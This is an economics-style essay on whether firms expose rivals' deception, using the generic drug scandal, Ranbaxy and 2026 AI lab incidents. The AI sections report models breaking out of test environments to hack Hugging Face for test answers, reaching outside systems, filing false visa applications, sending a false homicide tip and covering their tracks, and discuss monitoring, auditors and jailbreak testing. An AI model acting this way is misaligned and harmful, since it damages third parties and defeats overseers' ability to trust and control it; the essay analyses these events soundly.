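If the regulator spares honest firms, the rival loses no trust whatever it does, and any net gain is enough. More generally, let p be the chance that the truth will come out anyway and s the rival's share of the lost trust. The rival speaks when

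b − r > (1 − p) × s

| Case | Trust lost by speaking | Expected loss from silence | b − r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure 1/2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of exposure 9/10 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Rival holds half the industry | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Regulator spares all honest firms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator spares only the firm that speaks | 0 | 20 | −20 |

A shared loss of trust therefore gives rivals a reason to pay for inspections before an incident, but a reason to keep quiet once a firm has hidden something. A rival might still privately press the guilty firm to come forward, but a threat to report it is believable only if b − r is more than 20.

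The market leader, which would have disclosed an incident of its own, has the most to lose by revealing another firm's. It may also gain the most customers, so its size gives it reasons both for and against revealing the incident.

The bottom row shows the value of a reputation for honesty. If the regulator keeps trusting the firm that spoke up and doubts those that stayed silent, speaking up pays even when retaliation costs up to 20 more than the new business brings in. This requires the regulator to make that distinction and the rival to expect it.

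Repeated dealings can make the rival more or less likely to speak. Suppose the deception also takes $10 million a year from the rival, and the rival values each year's loss at 80% of the previous year's. The total loss is then 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $50 million. There is an even chance that someone else will stop the deception, so speaking saves an expected $25 million. That is more than $20 million, so the rival speaks even if b and r cancel out. But competitors who will deal with each other for years, as partners or in a trade association, can also punish an informer for years, which raises r.

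### What Mylan gained and lost

Mylan fits the case of a rival that a continuing wrong was slowly damaging. McKnight told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alternative was to "sit back and watch our company slowly wither away and die". Mylan had already tried for years to deal with the problem privately, and it approached Congress about 15 months after the former chemist's tip.

Mylan's shares rose 173% in 1989, from about $9 to about $24, while the Pink Sheet's index of 41 drug stocks rose 37.5%. With some 35 million shares, Mylan gained more than $500 million in value. The newsletter credited its image as the good guy among tarnished competitors. Some of the rise came from a promising Parkinson's drug that FDA approved in June. Mylan acquired half of the company that owned the drug, and Bolar owned the other half.

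Mylan also sued four competitors and several former FDA chemists for more than $200 million. It left the industry's main trade association that summer because the group could "no longer speak for us", the Pink Sheet reported. McKnight called for a new association with "very rigorous standards". Having exposed its rivals, Mylan also wanted a body to keep them honest, as the model would suggest for a firm that still had trust to protect.

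Retaliation is harder to measure. McKnight testified that an FDA employee had told Mylan it would never win approvals for its factory in Puerto Rico. Barr Laboratories, another company that testified, said an FDA inspector arrived at its main factory on the afternoon of the hearing. Dingell demanded a list of the FDA employees who had known of the visit in advance, to be delivered by the next evening. The president of a third company, Barre National, said he did not fear reprisals, but the employee who dealt with FDA every day was worried.

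FDA later hired three consultants to look into the complaints. They found no evidence that the agency had retaliated against Mylan or Barr, according to the Pink Sheet. One of them, an agent from the inspector general's office, thought officials had discriminated "against the entire industry, as opposed to any one company". Another said the problems had affected the top 20 or 30 companies.

Mylan's approvals support the consultants' view. FDA approved eight of its generic drugs in the year before the scandal broke and three in 1989, a fall of 62%, compared with 61% for all companies. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that FDA either punished Mylan for speaking or trusted it more. In the model's terms, Mylan lost as much of FDA's trust as the rest of the industry did, but came out ahead because investors, and perhaps customers, rewarded it.

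### The generic drug industry after the scandal

Senator Orrin Hatch, who had helped to write the 1984 law, presented the approval figures at a hearing in June 1991.

| Year | Generic drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 720 |
| 1987 | 713 |
| 1988 | 684 |
| 1989 | 265 |
| 1990 | 60 |

By then an average review took more than 30 months, longer than for a new drug. The inspector general counted 141 approvals in fiscal year 1991, so the recovery had begun, but approvals were still at about a fifth of their earlier level.

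A staff shortage could explain part of the fall in approvals, since some reviewers had taken bribes and had to go. But one consultant, the pharmacist Arthur Kibbe, estimated that an efficient agency with FDA's 1991 staff could approve 20 to 25 generic drugs a month. In 1990 FDA had approved five a month. Another consultant described officials rechecking data that FDA had already approved. Both points suggest that FDA had become much less willing to trust companies' word, although its managers may also have stopped trusting their own reviewers. Reviewers who had seen colleagues go to prison also had little reason to speed up any company's application.

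Inspections changed as well. FDA's investigators began taking at least three of a company's applications on each visit and checking them against the factory's records, according to Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*. The Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* reported the results for a dozen companies that FDA had singled out. FDA had picked those companies because it already had suspicions, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. In September 1989 the agency moved on to 20 more manufacturers, including some makers of brand-name drugs.

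A wider check found signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws in at least seven of the 20 largest generic companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’*. An FDA official who knew these results had good reason to doubt a generic company he knew nothing else about.

The slowdown hurt some honest firms less than others. Companies with drugs already on the market faced fewer new competitors, which may partly explain why investors liked Mylan. Makers of brand-name drugs gained too. SmithKline had regained its monopoly on Dyazide by mid-1989. Hatch thought the public would lose about $2 billion if generic versions of ten major drugs were delayed by 30 months.

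Direct evidence on sales and public confidence is thin. *Survey Of Pharmacists* (1996) reports that the scandal shocked consumers, prescribers, pharmacists and insurers, among others. But the FDA tested the 30 leading generic drugs, which made up 76% of the market, and announced that they were safe. Investors did not seem to expect buyers to abandon generics. Shares in Biocraft, another generic company, rose 76% in 1989, even though Dingell's subcommittee had said the company had serious manufacturing problems.

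The approvals collapsed before Congress passed a new law, and no bill on the subject seems to have been pending when the scandal broke. If only politics mattered, honest companies should have noticed little until a law passed. If regulators could tell honest companies from dishonest ones, Mylan's approvals should have held up. This is the clearest case so far of a whole industry losing its regulator's trust, but it is unusual because many of the leading firms, and the regulator's own staff, had done something wrong.

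### The law of 1992

Dingell introduced a first bill in 1990. Brand-name drug makers argued that it should cover only generic companies, since only they had bribed officials and submitted false data. The generic companies' association replied with a report on misconduct in the brand-name business, according to Medtech Insight's *Rep. Dingell’s FDA Bill Should Retain Generic Focus, PMA Asserts*. Each group was trying to keep suspicion and regulation focused on the other.

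The U.S. *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* let the government bar offenders from the drug approval business, a penalty known as debarment. The House had passed its version 413 to 0. President George H. W. Bush's administration had supported debarment but wanted officials to be free to decide whether to bar a convicted company, according to Bush's *Statement of Administration Policy*.

The act requires FDA to bar some offenders and lets it choose whether to bar others, depending partly on whether the misconduct involved a generic drug application. A later staff report for the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations describes this division. Generic companies therefore faced stricter rules than their brand-name competitors, but the act punished offenders rather than the whole industry. Honest companies lost far more from the slow reviews than from the law.

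The delays were also spread unfairly. In 1992 the inspector general found that FDA still assigned applications much as it had before the scandal. Some reviewers had 5 files waiting and others had 53. When five companies applied on the same day to sell the same painkiller, a supervisor gave all five applications to one chemist, against FDA policy. Some applications had waited over 500 days, while others that arrived much later had already had their first review. Mylan had exposed the people who abused the system, but the system was still open to abuse.

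### Ranbaxy and the employee who reported it

An insider reported the next major generic drug fraud. Ranbaxy, then a large Indian drug maker, submitted false data from its factories in India to the FDA. Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy director, found the problems, and the company's managers learned of them but did not correct them. According to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), Thakur said this left him "with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities".

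FDA barred about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the United States in 2008, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and stopped reviewing drugs from one plant, according to Business Standard. In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including making false statements to the government, and agreed to pay $500 million (Eban 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). Thakur received $48.6 million under the False Claims Act, which lets a person who reports fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money.

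Competitors did attack Ranbaxy, but only after FDA had made the accusation public. Ranbaxy had the right to be the only generic seller of the cholesterol drug Lipitor for the first 180 days of sales, which could bring in almost $600 million. In March 2011 Mylan sued FDA to end that right, arguing that Ranbaxy had based its application on false data. The court dismissed the case, and GaBI Online's *Mylan’s attempt to stop Ranbaxy’s Lipitor exclusivity fails* explains that Mylan had no tentative approval of its own and was not first in line. Mylan said it was acting for the larger good of the industry, according to Scrip's *Mylan claims good Samaritan cause in FDA case over generic Lipitor*. That may be so, but there is a simpler reason under the model. By 2011 the industry had already lost whatever trust it was going to lose over Ranbaxy, so p was 1 and any net gain in business was enough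 to make suing worthwhile.

Ranbaxy's punishment accidentally hurt at least one competitor, Mylan, without anyone needing to distrust Mylan. Ranbaxy was first in line to sell a generic version of the blood-pressure drug Diovan. When the last protection on Diovan expired in September 2012, FDA still had not decided on Ranbaxy's application, and this held up Mylan's, which had been filed four years earlier (FDA Law Blog's *FDA Sued Over Generic Diovan 180-Day Exclusivity* (2012)). In 2014 FDA acted against Ranbaxy more directly. It withdrew the company's tentative approvals for two other drugs and ruled that it had forfeited its 180-day exclusivity for one of them (Karst (2014), in *Ranbaxy Sues FDA Over Stripped Tentative Approvals for Generic VALCYTE and NEXIUM*).

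Bachmann and colleagues measured Volkswagen's effect on other German carmakers, but no study seems to have measured whether suspicion of Ranbaxy spread to other Indian drug makers. FDA's main penalties applied to Ranbaxy's own drugs and factories. In *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, the law firm Wiley interpreted the settlement as extending False Claims Act cases to generic companies, wherever they were based. A useful study would compare FDA's review times for applications from other Indian factories with those for factories elsewhere, before and after 2009.

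Mylan's good reputation from 1989 did not protect it from later doubts, and probably should not have. About three decades later, FDA inspectors found shredded quality records at Mylan, and the agency drafted a warning letter but never sent it, according to Financial Advisor's *America's Love Affair With Cheap Drugs Has a Hidden Cost*. Mylan said the testing in question was unrelated to products on sale.

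### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Competitors seldom expose fraud, although Mylan did. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first set the exposure in motion, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credited short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, if heavy bets against the company's shares came before the news. Someone outside the company's management and board exposed the alleged fraud in 152 cases.

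| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
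| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Clients and competitors together exposed seven of the frauds, so competitors alone may have exposed fewer. None of the seven was in health care, and none ended after the accounting reforms of July 2002.

Employees have better information, but using it can damage their careers. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, the government pays many of the bills, and the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after accounting for regulation and the number of management layers in each company, and there was no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous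 lawsuits. Successful whistleblowers collected $46.7 million on average, close to Thakur's award. In the exposing model, such a reward adds directly to b, and a regulator could in principle offer one to a competitor.

The study has limits as evidence about rivals. Its cases began as shareholder lawsuits, and most concerned what companies told investors, not what they told the FDA or a car-safety agency. If a competitor quietly tipped off a reporter, the fraud would count as exposed by the media. The study also necessarily omits frauds that nobody exposed, including any that rivals knew about and kept to themselves.

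The figures also don't show why competitors speak up so rarely. They may fear damaging the industry's reputation, or they may not know about the fraud. The study found that people without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, though the effect faded in the largest cases. Mylan had suspected favoritism since about 1985, but it had nothing to show Congress until a former FDA chemist told it what was happening and a detective went through the garbage.

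## AI: how one lab's incidents changed the climate for the others

Mylan had to send a detective to search an official's garbage to learn what its competitors were doing. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, AI labs began publishing accounts of their own failures, and one lab's account led another to search its own records. The White House, Congress, a federal regulator and a group of states then responded, sometimes to one lab and sometimes to all of them. None of these responses was based on a finding that a lab had deceived a regulator, so these events are a test of whether one lab's accidents, reported more or less honestly, can change the regulatory climate for its rivals.

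### From July to October

Before releasing a model, AI labs test how people could misuse it, including to break into computer systems. They often reduce the usual safeguards during these tests to see the most the model can do. On July 21, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before.

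OpenAI called these findings preliminary and kept adding to them. On July 28 it reported that its models had also got into a few accounts on other companies' services, though it had found nothing else as serious. The next day it said it was working with the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, and with METR and Redwood Research, which were to assess how the models had behaved.

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start checking its records on July 23. A week later Anthropic published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Across six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company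 that provided the test environment, had noticed. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

Meta reported an incident in August, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Within hours OpenAI paused training of its newest models for the second time in three months. The improvements it had made after July had proved insufficient (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

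On October 9, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. A State Department official said an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

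### Late, partial or false

When a lab discloses an incident three months after it happened, the lab may have poor monitoring and have taken that long to notice, or it may lack candor and have noticed at once but waited to tell anyone. Outsiders can't tell which unless the lab gives the date on which it found out.

The earliest incidents in the July cases happened in April. Anthropic found the incidents about three months later, on July 24, told Irregular and the affected organizations it could reach on July 27, and told the public on July 30, six days after finding them. It took longer to report the visa applications. The model filed the first in May, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and it told the State Department on October 8. That last gap could be as long as two weeks, which is hard to judge without knowing what the company was checking in the meantime. All the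 discovery dates come from Anthropic. OpenAI's July account does not give the date its staff first noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI's first account was also partial, but it was labeled as such, while Cruise's first crash reports looked complete. Readers of a preliminary report expect more to come, so its omissions mislead them less.

It is less clear what OpenAI's managers knew before July. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 *New York Times* report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Ignoring a warning is bad management, but the company would have deceived officials if it had then assured them that its models were well contained. Basu's summary of the report does not include that allegation.

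When White House officials called Anthropic's incidents a "fraudulent" use of government systems, they were describing what the model had done, not accusing the company of lying. The model had submitted visa forms containing false information to a federal department without the company's approval. The department processed none of them, and the company reported them itself.

### What the White House asked of every lab

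On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
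2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three.

Under the accord's first layer, companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The other three companies accepted the same terms. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

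The tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic reported the incidents on government systems. The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, declared that all AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

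This is the clearest spillover in the sequence because officials stated the connection themselves. They said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why the task force existed, and in the same statement they addressed every other company. Anthropic had volunteered the report that prompted the demand. In the earlier cases, rivals had reason to fear another firm's lies, but here they had reason to fear its voluntary disclosure, at least if they preferred to report on their own schedule.

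The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which are still voluntary. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. SpaceX appears in the list in place of xAI.

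### Congress, the FTC and the states

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) treated as a rare moment of agreement between the parties.

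The agreement did not last. On the day of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. That week a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, so his party was not enough to block a bill.

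On September 30, a day after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that an FTC official said the agency had opened the inquiry before OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI's disclosure therefore cannot have started the inquiry, though the disclosures may have changed what it covers. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that on October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and that it planned to make senior executives testify.

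Even if the FTC finds deception, it may not be deception of a regulator. Under the law the FTC enforces, a company deceives when a claim or omission that matters is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. A company that told business customers its agents ran in sealed environments might have misled those customers without telling a regulator anything. Brinsa also cautions that an investigation is not a finding. But the FTC's demands do test the labs' candor with a regulator. Before the demands, the labs had largely chosen which incidents to describe and in how much detail. An answer to the FTC that left out a known incident would be much closer to what Cruise did.

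States have acted separately. California already had an AI safety law, and on October 14 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI alone, under consumer protection laws, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit concerns a product on sale, not the July escapes during testing, so it is weak evidence that officials punished OpenAI for those escapes while sparing its competitors.

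### The four measures

| Measure | What happened by early December 2026 | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and permits | No change. A lab needed no federal permit to release a model. OpenAI paused its own training. | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| Inspections and data demands | The White House demanded immediate reports of incidents. Six companies promised to hire auditors. The FTC demanded documents. | All companies for reports, six for auditors, OpenAI and Anthropic for the first FTC demands |
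| Enforcement | State attorneys general sued OpenAI. The FTC's inquiry was still open. | OpenAI, and the companies under investigation |
| New rules or laws | Warner's bill failed to pass and the Senate talks stalled. The accord was voluntary. | Nobody yet |

Demands for information changed the most. The October reporting demand is difficult to classify because officials meant it to bind everyone but named no penalty. Unlike FERC's abandoned proposal on candor, companies were supposed to obey it at once, and a company that ignored it would be taking a risk without knowing how large.

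### Which view fits

The accord and the reporting demand are limited evidence that AI labs share regulators' trust. Both covered companies that had not caused the incidents behind them, and no law was about to pass, but at least three of the six signatories had reported incidents of their own. Officials who treated the labs alike may have been responding to what several had done, as the FDA was when it found problems at many generic drug makers. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note, argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though the case for one was much stronger by the end of September.

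The AI case offers little evidence for the view that only the deceptive firm bears the consequences, because nobody has shown that any firm deceived anyone. The lawsuit against OpenAI resembles what that view predicts, but the complaint is about something else.

The Senate passed no bill on AI safety that week because political support was missing. The other two of Kingdon's three streams were in place, since a serious problem had been in the news for ten weeks and senators had written proposals. But Trump thought the fears exaggerated and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the White House chose self-regulation. The Theranos years were similar, when FDA also had a draft waiting but not enough support.

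Politics does less to explain the demand of October 9, which came from the same administration that had settled for voluntary promises ten days earlier. The administration may have acted because incidents had piled up. Officials may also have considered filing false visa applications worse than what OpenAI's agents had done on federal websites over the summer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose site was among them, said that nobody had reached nonpublic information. A third possible explanation is dislike of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, is described by Basu as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters and the industry's leading advocate of slowing down. The two disclosures came two weeks apart and both involved federal websites, but they differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

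### What candor earned

OpenAI received some credit for its July disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and Anthropic commended it for publishing. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it. In terms of the worked example of hiding, the chance of exposure was high, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

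Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet, since the two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything and it was still trying to contact the third. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of candor, although OpenAI's announcement had probably made exposure more likely by showing everyone what to look for. The reception was mixed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure reflected real worry or marketing. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) introduced the story with OpenAI's rogue models, so readers read about the two companies' incidents together.

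Officials gave Anthropic no visible advantage either. The FTC sent its demands to both labs on the same day, and the White House's response to Anthropic's October report used the harshest language of this sequence, and perhaps of the year, about an AI company's incidents. Like a rival deciding whether to speak up, a lab has more reason to report its own incident if it expects officials to spare the firm that speaks. The events of autumn 2026 gave labs little reason to expect that. However, Anthropic might have fared much worse if the State Department had traced the applications first.

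The incidents do not seem to have deterred investors. In late September Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That delay may be a real setback from the incidents, one that Anthropic did not suffer.

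Disclosure counts are also a poor measure of safety, because an official who ranked labs by them would reward the ones that searched least. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. A lab that had never looked would have had nothing to report and might have seemed safer. Brinsa relays an Axios report that the two labs and some independent researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of models escaping their restrictions or trying to. Most are not known to have harmed anyone, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behavior.

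### Why labs are harder to tell apart than robotaxi companies

California could stop Cruise and let Waymo keep driving because each company held its own permits. Federal officials had no similar power over an AI lab. They could ask all the labs for something or sue one of them, with few options in between. The Senate draft would have let them block a particular model, and so act against one lab while leaving the others alone.

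A robotaxi crash also happens on a public street, with witnesses and an injured person, whereas the lab holds most of the records of an AI incident. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had reached, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organizations for their version. Government agencies could give their own accounts, and they added details. Anthropic's October report mentioned a sensitive form on a real website, while the State Department supplied the number of applications and the months they arrived. The evaluation organization Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The department found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases.

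The labs' methods are similar too. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been testing powerful models with reduced safeguards, whereas the fault in Cruise's software was specific to Cruise. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "we can't trust them completely" to report on their own models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan is not hostile to the companies, having just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder.

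In July, Anthropic argued that its case differed from OpenAI's. It said that it had found its incidents through its own review, that its models had used a connection left open by mistake while OpenAI's had broken out of isolation, and that its newest model had stopped when it realized the target was real. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is plausible for those incidents, but three incidents with three models are too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic acknowledged. The October cases are harder to blame on a badly set up test, because in some of them Claude had worked around a website's restrictions. Anthropic called them significantly less severe. An official without access to the records could not easily check either claim.

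### What outside testing changes

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing to the outside checker an honest lab would need to prove its honesty. OpenAI brought it in with Redwood Research to assess the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood were to publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript. Full access matters because a lab that chooses which transcripts to hand over is like Alder choosing which pumps to send.

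Spot checks of the kind FDA makes would do little. Suppose an inspector had drawn 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random. Six of them contained an incident, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

To have an even chance, the inspector would have to read about 15,400 runs. Reading that many requires software, but Chan called the AI tools that investigators had used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Chan's colleague Sam Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks. If a model can alter the record of what it did, even a lab that tries to be honest may give its regulator a false account.

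Outside testers can miss things too. Anthropic's July incidents happened in an environment that an outside partner provided, and for about three months neither company noticed that the environment was connected to the internet.

The FTC plans to ask METR for information too. The agency could then compare a lab's answers with the evaluator's files, much as federal and California officials compared what Cruise had told each of them. But a lab that expects its evaluator's notes to reach the FTC may show the evaluator less, and an evaluator that depends on labs for access may write down fewer doubts.

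The accord's auditors will be in a weaker position than METR would be with full transcripts, unless the companies agree to give them equal access. Each company hires its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one, as banks once shopped for favorable credit ratings. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, whereas the nuclear industry's institute must make sure that the government learns of a reportable problem if the utility does not report it. The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

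## Whether AI labs have reason to police each other's candor

A lab's rivals don't answer to it, unlike the auditors that six companies have promised to hire. Rivals also know its technology better than most officials do and stand to win its customers. Mylan was in much the same position when it went to Congress. No AI lab seems to have gone to a regulator with evidence that a competitor had deceived the regulator. The labs may not know of any deception, or they may see no profit in reporting it.

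In the exposing model, a firm that knows about a rival's deception speaks up when

b − r > (1 − p) × s

Here b is the extra business it would win, r the retaliation, p the chance that the truth would come out anyway, and s its share of the industry's lost trust.

### What one lab can find out about another

The model assumes that a rival already knows about the deception. Among AI labs, that is the hardest condition to meet, although anyone can buy access to a released AI model and test it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some of their own models' safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four models that then powered ChatGPT.

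OpenAI found that Claude was best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more up. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own models. Anthropic also found three of the OpenAI models more likely to help with abuse, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs. Both companies published results that reflected poorly on themselves as well as on their competitor. OpenAI wrote that labs should continue to "hold each other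 accountable".

The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models measured how the models behaved, and a lab can be truthful about a model that behaves badly. To catch a lab misleading a regulator, a rival would have to compare its own results with what the lab had told officials and rule out an honest difference in method. OpenAI warned against close comparisons because each company knew its own models better. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the software that graded the answers, and an outsider could easily have taken the original gap in scores for a lie.

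Tests of this kind also need the other lab's consent, and a lab with something to hide could refuse. That same summer, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of use. The 2026 problems arose in test runs and internal work whose records stayed inside the labs. Anthropic took about three months to notice what its own models had done, so a competitor had little chance of noticing first.

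A missing safety report is much easier to spot than a misleading one. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticized the omission online, and Marks called it "reckless". xAI published a report the next month. Because anyone could see that the report was missing, the two researchers needed no inside knowledge to object, and the omission deceived no one.

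A researcher who moves between labs knows far more than an outsider, including which tests looked bad and who decided to release the model anyway. But the researcher usually owes the old employer confidentiality, and a lab that used the information could face a trade-secrets suit. Mylan's best tip came from a former employee of the regulator, who described colleagues there rather than a competitor's laboratory.

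A lab is therefore more likely to suspect than to know. Suppose it puts the chance that its suspicion is right at q, and a wrong accusation would cost it c in credibility. It speaks when

q × (b − (1 − p) × s) > r + (1 − q) × c

The left side is what the lab expects to gain if it is right. The right side is the retaliation, which comes whether or not the lab is right, plus the expected loss from being wrong. If q is 1, the condition is the same as before.

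Suppose b is $60 million, s is $40 million, p is ½, r is $10 million and c is $20 million. A lab that is certain its criticism is right gains $30 million by speaking. If its probability of being right, q, is ½, both sides equal $20 million and it breaks even, so a lab that thinks it is more likely wrong than right keeps quiet. For a missing report, q is close to 1, but for events inside a competitor's test environment it is usually much lower. Labs should therefore criticize each other mostly for things that regulators can already see.

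### What speaking up would bring and cost

The gain in business is hard to predict. It could be large, because a company that stops trusting one lab can move its work to another lab's model. But the incidents of 2026 did not seem to deter investors. Officials also gave Anthropic no visible credit for reporting its own incidents, so a lab that reported another lab's could hardly count on better treatment.

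An accused lab would probably retaliate by making an accusation in return. At least three labs have reported incidents of their own, and a lab that accuses a competitor gives it a reason to search those reports for omissions. The leading labs also share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an accusation would strain that cooperation for years.

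Each lab would bear a large share of the blame because there are so few labs. If three equal labs split the worked example's $200 million loss, each would lose about $67 million instead of $40 million. If the deception had an even chance of coming out anyway, a lab would need a net gain of more than $33 million, instead of $20 million, to make accusing a rival worthwhile. Labs have reason to expect shared blame, since the White House responded to Anthropic's October report with a demand on every AI company.

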